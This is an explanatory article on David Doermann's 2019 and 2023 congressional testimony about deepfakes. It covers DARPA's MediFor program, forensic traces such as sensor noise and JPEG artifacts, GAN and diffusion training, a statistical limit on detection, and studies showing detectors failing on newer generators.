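# David Doermann on the arms race between deepfake generation and detection

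## What Doermann said about the race, from DARPA to Congress

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with machine learning so that it looks or sounds real. A generator is the model or program that produces it. A detector is a program that estimates whether a file is synthetic or manipulated. Detectors are the automated part of media forensics, the study of files for evidence of where they came from and how someone changed them. Cameras, edits and generators leave measurable marks in a file, often invisible to the eye, that forensic specialists call trace evidence.

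David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo in New York State, started the US military's research program on media forensics and later testified to Congress about deepfakes, in June 2019 and again in November 2023. He described the contest between people who make fake media and people who detect it as a race that may never be won. By the second hearing, he also thought that finding and removing fakes was no longer enough. He made these two claims at different times and on different grounds, though people often treat them as one.

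### DARPA and the MediFor program

Doermann was a research scientist at the University of Maryland before he joined DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in late 2013. DARPA pays for speculative research for the US military, and its program managers choose problems and fund outside teams to work on them. *Integrating Science with Service* (2018), a profile by UMIACS, his institute at Maryland, describes a DARPA portfolio that included machine translation in South Korea and voice analytics aboard military planes as well as the work on manipulated images.

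The University at Buffalo's page for journalists, *David Doermann*, credits him with overseeing a $150 million media forensics effort. But Representative Nick Langworthy, who introduced Doermann at the 2023 hearing, said the same sum covered computer vision, human language and voice analytics, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). Langworthy's version better fits the breadth of Doermann's career, so the $150 million is not the budget of the forensics program alone.

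That program was Media Forensics, or MediFor. According to DARPA's *Media Forensics*, the US government had historically relied on imagery from its own collection systems, whose integrity it could vouch for. With phones and consumer cameras, pictures now came from anyone, and even unskilled people could alter them. The forensic tools of the day covered only some aspects of the problem and did not scale. In *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2019) emphasized volume, saying that the government's image analysts were exceptionally competent but could not keep up with the spread of manipulated material by hand. MediFor's researchers set out to automate detection, which determines whether a file has been altered, and localization, which finds where in the picture the alteration is.

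The design combined the results of multiple detectors. According to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, each algorithm gave a file a numerical integrity score, and "fusion" algorithms combined the scores into one. Analysts could then start with the lowest-scoring files. DARPA distinguished three types of integrity. A file could fail digitally, for example through inconsistent pixels; physically, through shadows or motion that break the laws of physics; or semantically, by contradicting other information about the event.

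Doermann also wanted the system to report what had happened to a file, and he told Congress in 2019 that he disliked the word "authentication". People crop, recolor or otherwise modify practically everything they put online, so viewers would learn very little from a green checkmark for untouched files. A useful report has to distinguish adding a flower next to someone in a photograph from replacing the person's face, though both are modifications.

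Published dates for MediFor vary, mostly because they refer to different stages. Doermann told Congress in 2023 that DARPA began the program in 2014. The public call came later. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015), prospective researchers were to hear DARPA's plans on October 2, 2015. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* put the start in 2016, while NIST (2020), the US standards institute that evaluated the program's technology, dated it from 2017 to 2020. Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022) put the end in 2021. Doermann was most likely counting from the idea, and the others from the call, the research or the tests.

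Whichever of these dates is right, MediFor is older than the software that gave deepfakes their name. Doermann said so at the 2019 hearing and added that the program had adapted to include deepfakes. His appointment ended in 2018, before the program did. Matt Turek led it after him, and DARPA followed it with a second program, Semantic Forensics. When the committee's chairman asked in 2019 about putting a percentage on the likelihood of forgery, Doermann replied that MediFor had been working on such a scale, but that he had left partway through and did not know whether the researchers had succeeded.

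### June 2019: a race, but one worth running

Doermann was directing Buffalo's Artificial Intelligence Institute when he testified before the House Intelligence Committee on June 13, 2019. The other witnesses were Jack Clark of OpenAI, the law professor Danielle Citron and Clint Watts, a researcher on influence operations. A crudely doctored video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi had recently drawn millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours, and the chairman, Adam Schiff, wanted the platforms to have policies in place before the 2020 election.

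Representative Jim Himes was the first to use the phrase "cat-and-mouse game" in the House Intelligence Committee transcript *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), when he asked how soon undetectable deepfakes would arrive. Doermann repeated it later in an answer to Representative André Carson, predicting that manipulators who had learned to deceive the eye would move on to covering up their trace evidence.

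In his prepared remarks, Doermann described a "race" that "may never end, and may never be won". He wrote that manipulators outnumbered detectors by orders of magnitude, apparently meaning the people on each side, but he gave no figures. His description of the tools makes the imbalance easy to believe. A high school student with a gaming computer could download free software and data and train a generator overnight, while detection methods remained in laboratories. Doermann could only hope that social media companies were privately working on them.

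One good detector can check the output of any number of manipulators, so the imbalance in numbers does not decide the race on its own. The imbalance matters more if each detector works only on a narrow class of fakes, which was Doermann's assessment in 2019. He said the field had "point solutions", detectors that work on one kind of fake or one piece of software, but no general solution and no gatekeeper that could run without people.

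He then compared fake media with spam and malware. They may always be a problem, he argued, but defenders can make progress toward leveling the playing field, an image DARPA had also used to describe MediFor's purpose. The comparison is more hopeful than the sentence about never winning. People still use email despite spam because filters catch enough of it and spammers earn little enough from sending it. Doermann wanted to do something similar for fake media by closing the technical gap and making false information less attractive to spread "financially, socially, politically". In reply to Himes, he extended the malware comparison. Someone creates a fake once and others copy it across many platforms, he said, so companies could recognize the copies by a common signature and share what they knew, as security firms do with malicious code.

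Remarks at the hearing exposed a weak point in the analogy with spam. A spam message that gets through a filter usually wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time. Schiff argued that once someone has watched a deepfake, the damage is largely done, even if that person later accepts that it was false. Clark expected only a tiny minority of people who had seen the Pelosi video to learn that it was doctored. If they were right, a defense that catches most fakes, or catches them a day late, is less useful against deepfakes than against spam.

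Doermann still recommended continued work toward automated detection and filtering at scale, to check content before it spreads and not only after someone has questioned it. Citron, who also testified in 2019, believed there was an arms race too, but she disagreed about filtering. She told the committee that filtering deepfakes in advance was impossible with the technology of the day, and she doubted it would ever be possible, given the arms race.

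Doermann told Schiff that experts would eventually be able to apply every available technique to a file and still have some doubt that it was authentic. He also described a fear from the early days of MediFor that an adversary would one day synthesize an entire event, with pictures from several angles, video that seemed to come from different devices, and matching text. Unrest or retaliation might then follow before anyone could counter it. That autumn, he told the Financial Times that the pace of the technology had surprised him: "We knew it was coming, but not nearly this fast" (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *'Deepfake' videos to spread political misinformation*, 2019).

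### November 2023: detection and removal are not enough

Doermann returned to Congress on November 8, 2023, before a House Oversight subcommittee chaired by Representative Nancy Mace. Members at the 2019 hearing had asked mainly about foreign powers, elections and intelligence, but this time they began with a New Jersey high school where boys had used AI to make pornographic images of female classmates. Several speakers cited estimates that more than 90 percent of deepfakes were pornographic.

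In his opening statement, Doermann told the subcommittee that deepfakes were "no longer a problem that can be solved by simply detecting and removing" them wherever they appear online, and he asked for legislation. Later, Representative Eric Burlison asked whether AI could identify a deepfake video. "Not reliably enough," Doermann replied. He gave a rough figure of 85 percent, repeated that adversaries use AI to cover up trace evidence, and said again that "detection and trying to pull this stuff down is no longer a solution".

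The restatement is stronger than the original because it drops the word "simply". Taken alone, it sounds as though Doermann had given up on detection. Later that month, the Associated Press quoted a slightly different version, which the University at Buffalo reproduced in *Deepfakes from the Gaza war increase fears about AI's power to mislead* (2023). In that version, detection and removal were no longer "the" solution, and "a much bigger solution" was necessary. That wording is closer to the opening statement and to everything else he asked for that day.

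Doermann thought detection was worth pursuing. In his second *Statement for the Record* (2023), he acknowledged that deepfake technology keeps evolving to evade existing detection methods, but wrote that research and industry efforts to build better detection tools needed continued support.

Doermann also mentioned the race in his written statement, though not in his spoken remarks. "When it comes to the harm", he wrote, this is a race "we will likely never win". In 2019 he had only said that it might never be won. The new forecast is more pessimistic, but it is about harm, and a detector can work perfectly without preventing harm. In the New Jersey case, for example, a classmate's family does not need software to know that the pictures are fake, and proving it does not undo the humiliation. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organization WITNESS, said at the same hearing that with nonconsensual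 sexual deepfakes, whether the material is real or fake is often beside the point.

In 2023, Doermann said that detectors were not reliable enough and that society would probably not prevent the damage. Researchers can check the first claim by measuring detectors' error rates, but those rates cannot settle the second.

### What changed between the hearings

Doermann reused much of his 2019 text in his 2023 written statement, including his insistence that there is a race. In 2019 he then said that the better manipulators get, "the better the detectors need to be". In 2023 he said instead that "our solutions to combat them" must improve, and he called for a complete portfolio of technical, social and legislative actions, in which detectors were one item among several. He also dropped the sentence about manipulators outnumbering detectors and the comparison with spam and malware, although he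 still told the subcommittee that companies should share what they learn, as they do in cybersecurity.

Doermann's recommendations also changed between 2019 and 2023. In 2019 he made three in writing: tools for individuals, automated detection and filtering at scale, and pressure on social media companies. None of them was a new law. When a member asked about holding platforms to the standards of publishers, he answered that the horse had left the gate. In 2023 he wanted legislation on misuse and stronger privacy and consent laws. He no longer recommended automated filtering at scale, although he still expected technology companies to detect and mitigate deepfakes on their own platforms. His position on filtering was now much closer to Citron's.

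His assessment of the detectors also appears to have fallen, from reliable in 2019 to not reliable enough in 2023. Part of the drop is because he was answering different questions. In 2019 Doermann used "deepfakes" for the output of particular software, and told Representative Terri Sewell that the word was not a general concept. His claim of reliability covered known programs whose makers had not yet tried to hide their traces. Burlison asked about deepfakes in general, and Doermann's answer to that question would also have been discouraging in 2019, since he said then that no general solution existed. He also warned in 2019 that it was only a matter of time before detectors became less effective.

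The phrase "no longer" therefore overstates how much Doermann's view changed. He had never told Congress that detection and removal would be enough. In 2019 he said that the problem was social as well as technical, that it had no easy solution and that things would probably get much worse before they got better. He repeated most of this in 2023, but still ended his opening remarks at that second hearing by saying he had no doubt that people working together were smart enough to solve the problems they had created.

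In both written statements, Doermann attributed the progress of deepfakes to generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator competes with a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real data, and the generator adjusts until its output is hard to tell from real data. Doermann did not mention diffusion models, which generate images, video or sound by removing noise step by step, although by November 2023 popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion already used them.

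Doermann's latest known statement on detection is the Associated Press quotation of November 2023. Other researchers have since applied the language of the race to newer generators, as in *The Cat and Mouse Game* (2024), a paper on diffusion models and methods for detecting their output. Results on diffusion models test Doermann's argument on a technology he never discussed in his testimony to Congress.

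## How better generators wear away forensic evidence

In 2019 Doermann told Congress that detectors could reliably identify some deepfakes only because developers had concentrated on "visual deception, not on covering up trace evidence". According to the House Intelligence Committee transcript, he expected this to change, partly because some of the mechanisms that create deepfakes can also cover up the traces. He also told Himes that compression and low resolution, which may involve no intent to deceive, can destroy a video's camera fingerprint and much of its other trace evidence.

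Forensic evidence can disappear when someone deliberately removes it, a better generator leaves less of it, or a platform erases it while shrinking a file. How much this weakens a detector depends on what the detector measures.

### Evidence from the camera and the file

Metadata is the easiest evidence to read and to lose. A phone typically writes the time, the device model and sometimes the location into each photo, and an analyst can check whether those entries fit the picture. Anyone with the right software can rewrite them. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020), a review of the field, pointed out that social networks also routinely delete metadata on upload. At the 2023 hearing, Representative William Timmons suggested requiring metadata and treating any video without it as malicious. Doermann agreed that this could work in theory, but replied that people can forge metadata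 and that such a rule would be hard to enforce, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. Because social networks delete metadata, the rule would also treat genuine videos that had passed through them as malicious.

A camera's sensor also leaves the same faint noise pattern in every picture it takes, because small manufacturing flaws make some sensor elements respond slightly more or less than they should. Specialists call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity. An analyst estimates it by averaging the noise in many photos from the camera, then uses a filter to extract the noise from the questioned picture and compares the two region by region. A face pasted in from elsewhere does not carry the camera's pattern, so the match is poor in that region.

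Verdoliva considered sensor-noise analysis extremely powerful because it works regardless of how the forger altered the picture. But the analyst needs the camera itself or a collection of its photos, and the noise signal is so weak that leftover image content easily obscures it. Compression weakens the signal further because it saves space largely by discarding fine detail, such as sensor noise. Doermann added in 2023 that people can forge these camera fingerprints. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) supports him, describing experiments in which researchers misled forensic tools by removing camera traces from real images or imitating them in synthetic ones.

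Compression also creates evidence. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks, and faint discontinuities along their edges form a grid. An object pasted from another photo usually has a grid that does not line up with the one around it. If a forger changes part of a JPEG and saves the result, only the untouched area shows the effects of two rounds of compression. Doermann mentioned this residue to Representative Will Hurd in 2019, when he said that most forensic work was being done at this digital level.

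Recompressing or resizing an image easily spoils the traces that JPEG compression leaves in it. In examples that Verdoliva presented, methods based on these traces correctly located both a duplicated object and one pasted in from another photo. Their performance fell sharply once the image had been mildly recompressed (at a quality setting of 90) or shrunk to 90 percent of its size, both of which are common on social networks. Methods that looked for anomalies in the image's noise held up better.

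For deepfake videos, Verdoliva reproduced accuracy figures from an earlier benchmark that tested detectors at different levels of compression:

| Video quality | Features designed by hand | Deep network | Very deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| High quality | 77.1% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Low quality | 65.6% | 81.0% | 94.3% |

On uncompressed video, the choice of detector hardly mattered. On low-quality video, the older, hand-designed features were right only about two times in three, while the largest network was still right 94 percent of the time. The files must therefore still have contained much of the evidence that the hand-designed features could no longer detect. At least in this test, Doermann's warning about compression applies strongly to hand-designed tools but less so to large networks.

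The test was easy, however, because the detectors had trained on videos from the same collection. Verdoliva called this a very favorable setting that researchers rarely find in the real world. When a detector examines a video from a social network, its designers do not know which generator produced the video or how many times people have copied it.

Reposting a video can further weaken the forensic evidence. According to *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 212 works, platforms may resize, crop and re-encode a video, which suppresses the generator's traces and adds the platform's own artifacts. Each further download and upload can repeat the process. Compression can erase the traces of a small edit, such as a speaker's mouth altered to match new audio, before it affects evidence elsewhere.

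### Evidence from the generator and the scene

Many early deepfakes were face swaps. The software generated a face, often at limited resolution, then warped it to fit and blended it into a genuine frame. This left differences in texture, color or compression around the face that detectors could look for. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that a fully synthetic video has no boundary between generated and genuine regions. Developers didn't have to try to hide this evidence, because it disappeared when they began generating whole frames.

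Fully synthetic media can still carry statistical marks. GANs enlarge a small internal representation into a full image, and this upsampling can leave periodic patterns that an analyst can find by breaking the image down into spatial frequencies. Diffusion models usually work on a compressed version of the image and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. All the models in a family may share one decoder, so its characteristic errors can serve as a trace.

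These marks change when developers release a new version, fine-tune a model or process its output differently. A detector trained on one generator's marks may therefore miss another's, even if the second generator leaves just as many. Hasan (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, found a critical gap between current detectors and new generation techniques. Such a gap is permanent if the evidence is gone, but it can be closed if the detectors are relying on the wrong evidence.

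Other detectors look for errors in what a picture shows. Researchers have used eyes of different colors, an earring on one side only, irregular pupils, and mismatched reflections in the two eyes. In video they have also used unnatural blinking and the absence of the slight color changes that a heartbeat causes in skin. Verdoliva noted that visible errors survive resizing and compression, an advantage over pixel-level traces. But a fake that viewers can spot for themselves is less of a threat, and she expected the next generation of deepfakes to overcome such imperfections. Subtle bodily signals are more fragile than visible errors, and *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* lists them among the cues that platform processing can weaken.

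In his 2019 written statement, Doermann predicted that even the trained eye would soon be unable to tell real from fake. Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid, who published pioneering work on the use of image statistics in forensics in 2003, have since said something similar. Lyu, also a professor at Buffalo, wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate". Farid no longer trusts his own eyes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), and said that deepfakes were evading tools he had created. One expert's remark is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, but Farid's concerns software as well as eyesight, and Doermann had predicted that software would weaken.

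### What GAN training does and does not show

Doermann dated the rapid improvement in synthetic media to a 2014 paper that popularized GANs. In a GAN, the generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The second network, D, takes an image and produces a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both train on the same objective, where x is a real image and E means the average over many examples:

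min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training repeats two steps many times. First, the program gives D a batch of real images and a batch from G, and adjusts D to increase the total. This pushes D(x) toward 1 and D(G(z)) toward 0. Then the program holds D fixed and adjusts G to reduce the total, which means producing images that D scores as more likely to be real. G learns only from how D's score would change if the pixels of the generated image changed, and never receives real images.

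If D gives real images a score of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1 early in training, the total, using natural logarithms, is about −0.21. If G improves until D can only give every image 0.5, the total falls to about −1.39. In theory, with unlimited data, sufficiently powerful networks and perfect optimization, training ends at that point and the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

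A GAN's generator (G) trains against a discriminator (D), not against deployed forensic detectors. D's purpose is to train G, and developers usually discard it afterwards. Forensic researchers train their detectors later, on finished images, and often filter out the visible scene so that the network concentrates on noise. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) came close to saying that every GAN has practiced beating detectors when they wrote in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that "thousands of deep learning engineers are implicitly engaged in defeating detection". But researchers have identified individual GAN architectures from the fingerprints in their images, which would not have been possible if fooling D were enough to remove trace evidence.

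The argument is weaker still for diffusion models, which have displaced GANs in much of image and video generation. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real image, and the network predicts that noise. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error, E[‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²], where ε is the true noise, ε̂ the prediction, xₜ the noisy image and t the noise level. This objective does not reward the network for fooling a detector. Some developers add a second, GAN-style network, for example when they train the decoder, but the basic method does not need one.

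A broader version of the argument still holds, because both training methods reward output that resembles real data, and any detector has less to find as the resemblance improves. In 2023 Doermann wrote of "generators and manipulators" getting better, whereas in 2019 he had mentioned only manipulators. The later wording fits the broader version, since a generator's output can become harder to detect even when no one is trying to conceal anything.

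In 2023 Doermann told Burlison that every time researchers release a forensic detection tool, adversaries can use AI to deliberately cover up the trace evidence it relies on. Leibowicz and colleagues describe this as a "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible. They note that a private detector is more effective than a public one, but that journalists and human rights groups need access to good tools.

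Doermann had faced this choice at DARPA, and in 2019 he defended the decision to conduct MediFor's research openly, arguing that adversaries would learn from it anyway and that people needed the tools. He described a drawback of that policy in his remark to Burlison, but he gave no examples and did not say how often it happened. If a fake covers up the traces that one detector uses, a detector that uses different evidence may still catch it. AI has also helped forensic researchers, who Doermann wrote in 2019 would not have come so far in detecting trace evidence without deep learning.

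### The statistical limit on detection

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much difference between genuine and fake files is left to find. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions, one of genuine files and one of fakes, assign to the same set of files. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

A detector divides all possible files into those it flags and those it passes. Let F be the share of fakes it flags and R the share of genuine files it flags by mistake. If half the files are fake, its accuracy is ½F + ½(1 − R), or ½ + ½(F − R). Because F − R can never exceed TV, the best possible accuracy is:

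(1 + TV)/2

With TV = 0.7, the accuracy limit is 1.7/2, or 85 percent. Depending on how the distributions differ, a detector at that limit might catch 85 percent of fakes while flagging 15 percent of genuine files, or catch 70 percent of fakes with no false alarms. With TV = 0, no detector can do better than chance.

Doermann also estimated the performance of existing detectors at 85 percent in 2023, but we can infer little from that about the limit for any detector. If a detector is 85 percent accurate on an even mix of real and fake files, TV for those files must be at least 0.7. It could be much higher, in which case someone might still build a better detector. Poor results from existing detectors therefore cannot prove that the evidence has gone.

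The same mathematics supports Doermann's point about compression. If a platform processes genuine and fake files in the same way, the total variation distance (TV) between them cannot rise, so no detector working from the processed copies can outperform the best possible detector working from the originals.

Leibowicz and colleagues expected the contest over artifacts to end eventually, when synthetic media becomes indistinguishable from unmodified video. The formula describes what would happen then, but it is no evidence that real generators will reach TV = 0. Real networks train imperfectly on limited data, and components such as decoders leave their own marks. Fakes can look convincing even when TV is large, because TV also counts differences that no viewer could see. But a large TV does not guarantee that anyone can detect the fakes in practice, because the limit describes an ideal detector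 with complete knowledge of both distributions, which nobody has.

Several files from one source can also provide more evidence than a single file. Suppose a detector is right 85 percent of the time on both genuine and fake files, and an analyst has three independent files from a source that produces only one or the other. A majority vote will be right about 94 percent of the time, or about 97 percent with five files. Enough independent files can bring the best detector's error as close to zero as the analyst likes, unless TV is 0, in which case extra files do not help. Neighboring frames of one video are not independent, so they help much less than separate recordings, and exact copies add nothing.

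Doermann has long feared a wholly synthesized event, with many pieces of matching footage. The public might find that much footage persuasive, but analysts would have more files to test and more chances to find a contradiction between them.

### What examining a single file can settle

In 2019, Doermann told Sewell that he could tell with high confidence whether a particular video was fake. But he did not think a forensic result would settle whether people should believe the video. Hurd suggested that the most an analyst could do was list the changes to an image and leave users to judge its credibility, and Doermann agreed.

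Doermann explained that how much a change matters depends on what the file is for. If the FBI takes an image to court, changing even one pixel can damage its credibility. In an investigation, though, a grainy, heavily compressed surveillance video may still provide useful information.

Some deception leaves no trace in the file. Doermann gave Representative Joaquin Castro the example of innocent material that someone reuses to send a different message, and said this was almost not a deepfake problem. A perfect detector would pass the file as genuine, but the message would still be false. Doermann had made the opposite mistake with a surreal picture of the sky before a tornado in Maryland, which he assumed came from somewhere else, years earlier. Information from outside the file, found through a reverse image search and further research, showed him that the picture was real and had come from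 practically his own backyard.

Outside information is not always available. Schiff pointed out that a politician could not disprove a fake recording of a phone call by showing where they had been, because the call could have taken place at any time. Doermann replied that analysts could use voice verification and other tools, but that each side might reach a different conclusion, as in court. He said that in some cases there would be "nothing definitive".

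Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes a suspected AI video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace negotiations with Ukraine. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic specialists that WITNESS coordinates, ran its detection models on the video but could not get a conclusive result because the video's resolution was too low.

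## How detectors have fared against newer generators

Doermann told Congress in 2023 that detection was "85 percent maybe". Nobody can check this figure directly, because he did not name a dataset, a detector or a kind of media, or say how many of the errors were missed fakes and how many were false alarms (genuine files flagged as fake).

Accuracy also depends on what share of the test files are fake. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. About 86 percent of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been about 86 percent accurate on them, which is higher than Doermann's estimate.

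Many researchers therefore also report a detector's AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent. An AUC well below 50 percent means that the detector tends to rate genuine files as more suspicious than fakes. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the share of fakes or on the cutoff score above which the detector flags a file.

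Headlines about failing detectors often merge three questions: whether a detector that nobody updates fails on new generators, whether retraining restores its accuracy, and whether the best available detector is getting worse each year. Doermann's 2019 warning that detectors would become less effective could refer to any of these, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Detectors that nobody updates

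In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, ran a competition in which more than 2,000 participants trained detectors on a new collection of videos. Meta (2020) reported on the dataset's page that the top score on the public test data was 82.56 percent. The best model scored 65.18 percent on videos the entrants had never seen, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

The two scores belong to different models. The eventual winner ranked only fourth on the public data, and the next four finishers ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th, according to the Deepfake Detection Challenge website. The winner's score therefore probably fell by a little less than the 17 points between the two. Meta called the 65.18 percent "accuracy" in its announcement, but the other two pages give it as average precision, which measures how consistently a detector ranks fakes above genuine files. Three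 years before Doermann's estimate, detectors already performed much worse on unfamiliar videos.

Hasan's 2026 study ran ten detectors from 2018 to 2023, apparently without retraining them, on talking-head videos from ten generation methods, most of them published between 2022 and 2024. On five-second clips, the best detector had an average AUC of 72.5 percent and the worst 49.7 percent. Against AniFaceDiff, a diffusion model from 2024, the ten detectors averaged 48.7 percent, about what guessing would give.

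The paper argues that diffusion models are inherently harder to detect than GANs, but its results are mixed, and they suggest that the choice of clips can matter as much as the age of the detector. Another diffusion model, FADM, was the easiest to detect in the short clips, with an average AUC of 75.8 percent. On full-length videos, the detectors' average against AniFaceDiff rose to 79 percent, while their average against FaceFusion, a face-swapping tool, fell from 70.5 to 54.4 percent. The best detector on full-length videos was Xception, a design from 2019, at 83.2 percent.

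Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used more recent generators, including Seedance 2.0 and Kling, in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They collected 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other crises, then gave the first frame of each, with a text prompt, to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. Because each fake started from the same picture as a genuine clip, a detector could gain little from differences in subject matter.

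Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 67.6 to 98.6 percent on public reference data but averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 percent on the new collection. Two AI models trained specifically to recognize generated video were also unreliable. BusterX++ caught only 4 to 9 percent of the fakes. Skyra fell to about 55 percent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on genuine and on fake videos) when the researchers labeled the frames with numbers instead of timestamps. That change should barely affect a detector that works from the pictures.

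When the generators worked from text alone, the seven detectors' average AUC was 33.4 percent, whereas random guessing would give about 50 percent. The detectors were responding to a real difference between the genuine and generated videos, but they tended to rate the genuine ones as more likely to be fake. The difference may have been in subject matter, since the average rose to 50.9 percent when the fakes began with genuine frames. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reported that the AUC of TSM, a general-purpose video classifier, ranged from 29 percent on one generator to 72 percent on another.

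Lin and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that people had actually shared, using 232 images and 173 videos from 2018 to September 2025. None of the twelve academic detectors reached an AUC of 75 percent on either type of media. The researchers also tested three detectors from DARPA's Semantic Forensics program. The best of these had an AUC of 57 percent on images and 66 percent on videos, and one classified 99 percent of the fake images as genuine.

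Many of the older detectors target particular kinds of manipulation, such as GAN images, which fits Doermann's 2019 description of the field as a set of point solutions. The DARPA tools may also no longer receive updates. Lin and colleagues did not conclude that DARPA's researchers had designed the tools badly.

Doermann expected manipulators to cover up trace evidence deliberately, but a new generator alone can be enough to defeat a detector that nobody updates. Detectors failed on fakes that Hasan's team and Liang's team made with ordinary generators, and neither team reported trying to hide the traces. The fakes that Lin and colleagues collected may include deliberate concealment, but their results do not separate its effect from other causes.

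### What human viewers notice

People did much better than the detectors in Hasan's study. The team paid 271 participants to rate 20 silent, five-second clips each, on a scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera". The averaged ratings had an AUC of 93.1 percent. The AUC rose to 99.4 percent for AniFaceDiff, on which the detectors performed at about chance, so those clips contained plenty of evidence that the detectors missed.

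Participants rated a shared set of 320 videos, with each video receiving about 17 ratings. Averaging these ratings is more reliable than using one person's opinion, but it still caught only 71 percent of the fakes overall, and less than half of those from a group of four advanced generators that included Microsoft's VASA-1. About 99 percent of the videos that participants called fake were fake. Participants with more experience of AI tools made fewer errors.

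Liang and colleagues' reviewers identified 68.6 percent of the videos from open-source generators as fake, but only 52.9 percent of those from closed-source ones. They identified 45.1 percent of the videos from Kling and 40.7 percent of those from Seedance 2.0. Viewers will therefore often accept a clip from one of the better generators of 2026 as real. These percentages cover only fake videos, so they don't measure how often the reviewers mistook genuine videos for generated ones.

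All five reviewers accepted 633 of the generated videos as real. On that subset, the seven conventional detectors had an average AUC of 47.5 percent, and Google's Gemini had a balanced accuracy of about 55 percent. Liang and colleagues concluded that videos that mislead people are also difficult for detectors. These videos were difficult, but the conventional detectors were also close to guessing on the whole collection, so the result does not establish that videos that fool people are harder for software than the others.

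### The effect of retraining

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much detectors improve when trained on newer fakes. Their files came mainly from TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit website where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious media. The collection contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, in 52 languages.

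The researchers ran open-source detectors as their developers had released them, then retrained them on 60 percent of the collection and tested them on the remaining 40 percent. In December 2024 they also tested 22 commercial models, which they did not retrain. The table gives the highest AUC in each group:

| Media | Open-source, as released | Open-source, retrained | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
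| Video | 63% | 82% | 79% |
| Audio | 58% | 92% | 93% |
| Images | 56% | 73% | 90% |

The open-source models in the first column had AUCs of 94 to 100 percent on the datasets their developers originally used. Retraining recovered most of the loss for audio and more than half for video. It helped less with images, probably because there were too few of them to retrain large networks. The best retrained video model had a slightly higher AUC than the best commercial one. Chandra and colleagues suggested that the commercial tools may outperform the open-source ones mainly because of their training data.

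Two of the open-source video detectors, as released, were on average 21.3 percentage points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. Retraining reduced the gap to 5.4 points. The videos did contain evidence that they were fake, and the detectors had failed mostly because they had not been trained on similar videos.

Some weaknesses remained after retraining. Before retraining, detectors were 17.4 points less accurate on videos where the manipulation was somewhere other than a face, such as in an object or a location, than on other videos. Afterwards the gap was 35.5 points, because retraining improved accuracy more on the other videos. Retrained audio detectors were about 18 points less accurate on clips with background music, which anyone can add to a fake voice recording.

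The test also favored retraining because the training and test files came from the same collection and the same year, so many of them probably came from the same generators. The study shows that detectors can catch up once researchers have collected and labeled a new generator's output, but not that those detectors will recognize the next generator. Researchers also have to do this work while the fakes are already circulating.

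Some detectors may need a new cutoff more than new training. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) presents VINA, a detector that learns from images and videos together. On high-resolution videos from advanced commercial generators, VINA had an average precision of 95.1 percent but an accuracy of only 77.1 percent. It usually scored fakes higher than genuine videos, but its cutoff for calling a video fake was in the wrong place. Average precision is inflated if most of the test files are fake, but this result is still some of the best evidence that software can find traces in the output of current generators.

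Lin and colleagues saw the same problem in a commercial image detector called Winston, which had an AUC of 86 percent but an accuracy of 62 percent. Choosing a better cutoff requires files already known to be real or fake, which ordinary users rarely have, and a cutoff that works for current generators may not work for later ones.

Chandra and colleagues estimated that forensic analysts would be at least 90 percent accurate on their collection, which no commercial model achieved. They based the estimate on how often their own labelers agreed with one another, not on tests of analysts, and two people can agree on a wrong answer. The labelers also looked for original sources, read fact-checkers' articles, and checked lip movements and anatomy, whereas a detector examines a single file. For some audio, they called a recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors had also done so, which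 probably inflates the commercial audio scores.

### Whether the best detectors are getting worse

To measure a decline in the best detectors, researchers would have to test each year's leading tools on comparable samples of that year's fakes, which none of these studies did. In their review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) describe an arms race and call generalization across generators the field's "central open challenge". That supports the claim that detectors fail on fakes from unfamiliar generators, but it doesn't show that the best detectors are getting worse, because each year's best could have the same weakness.

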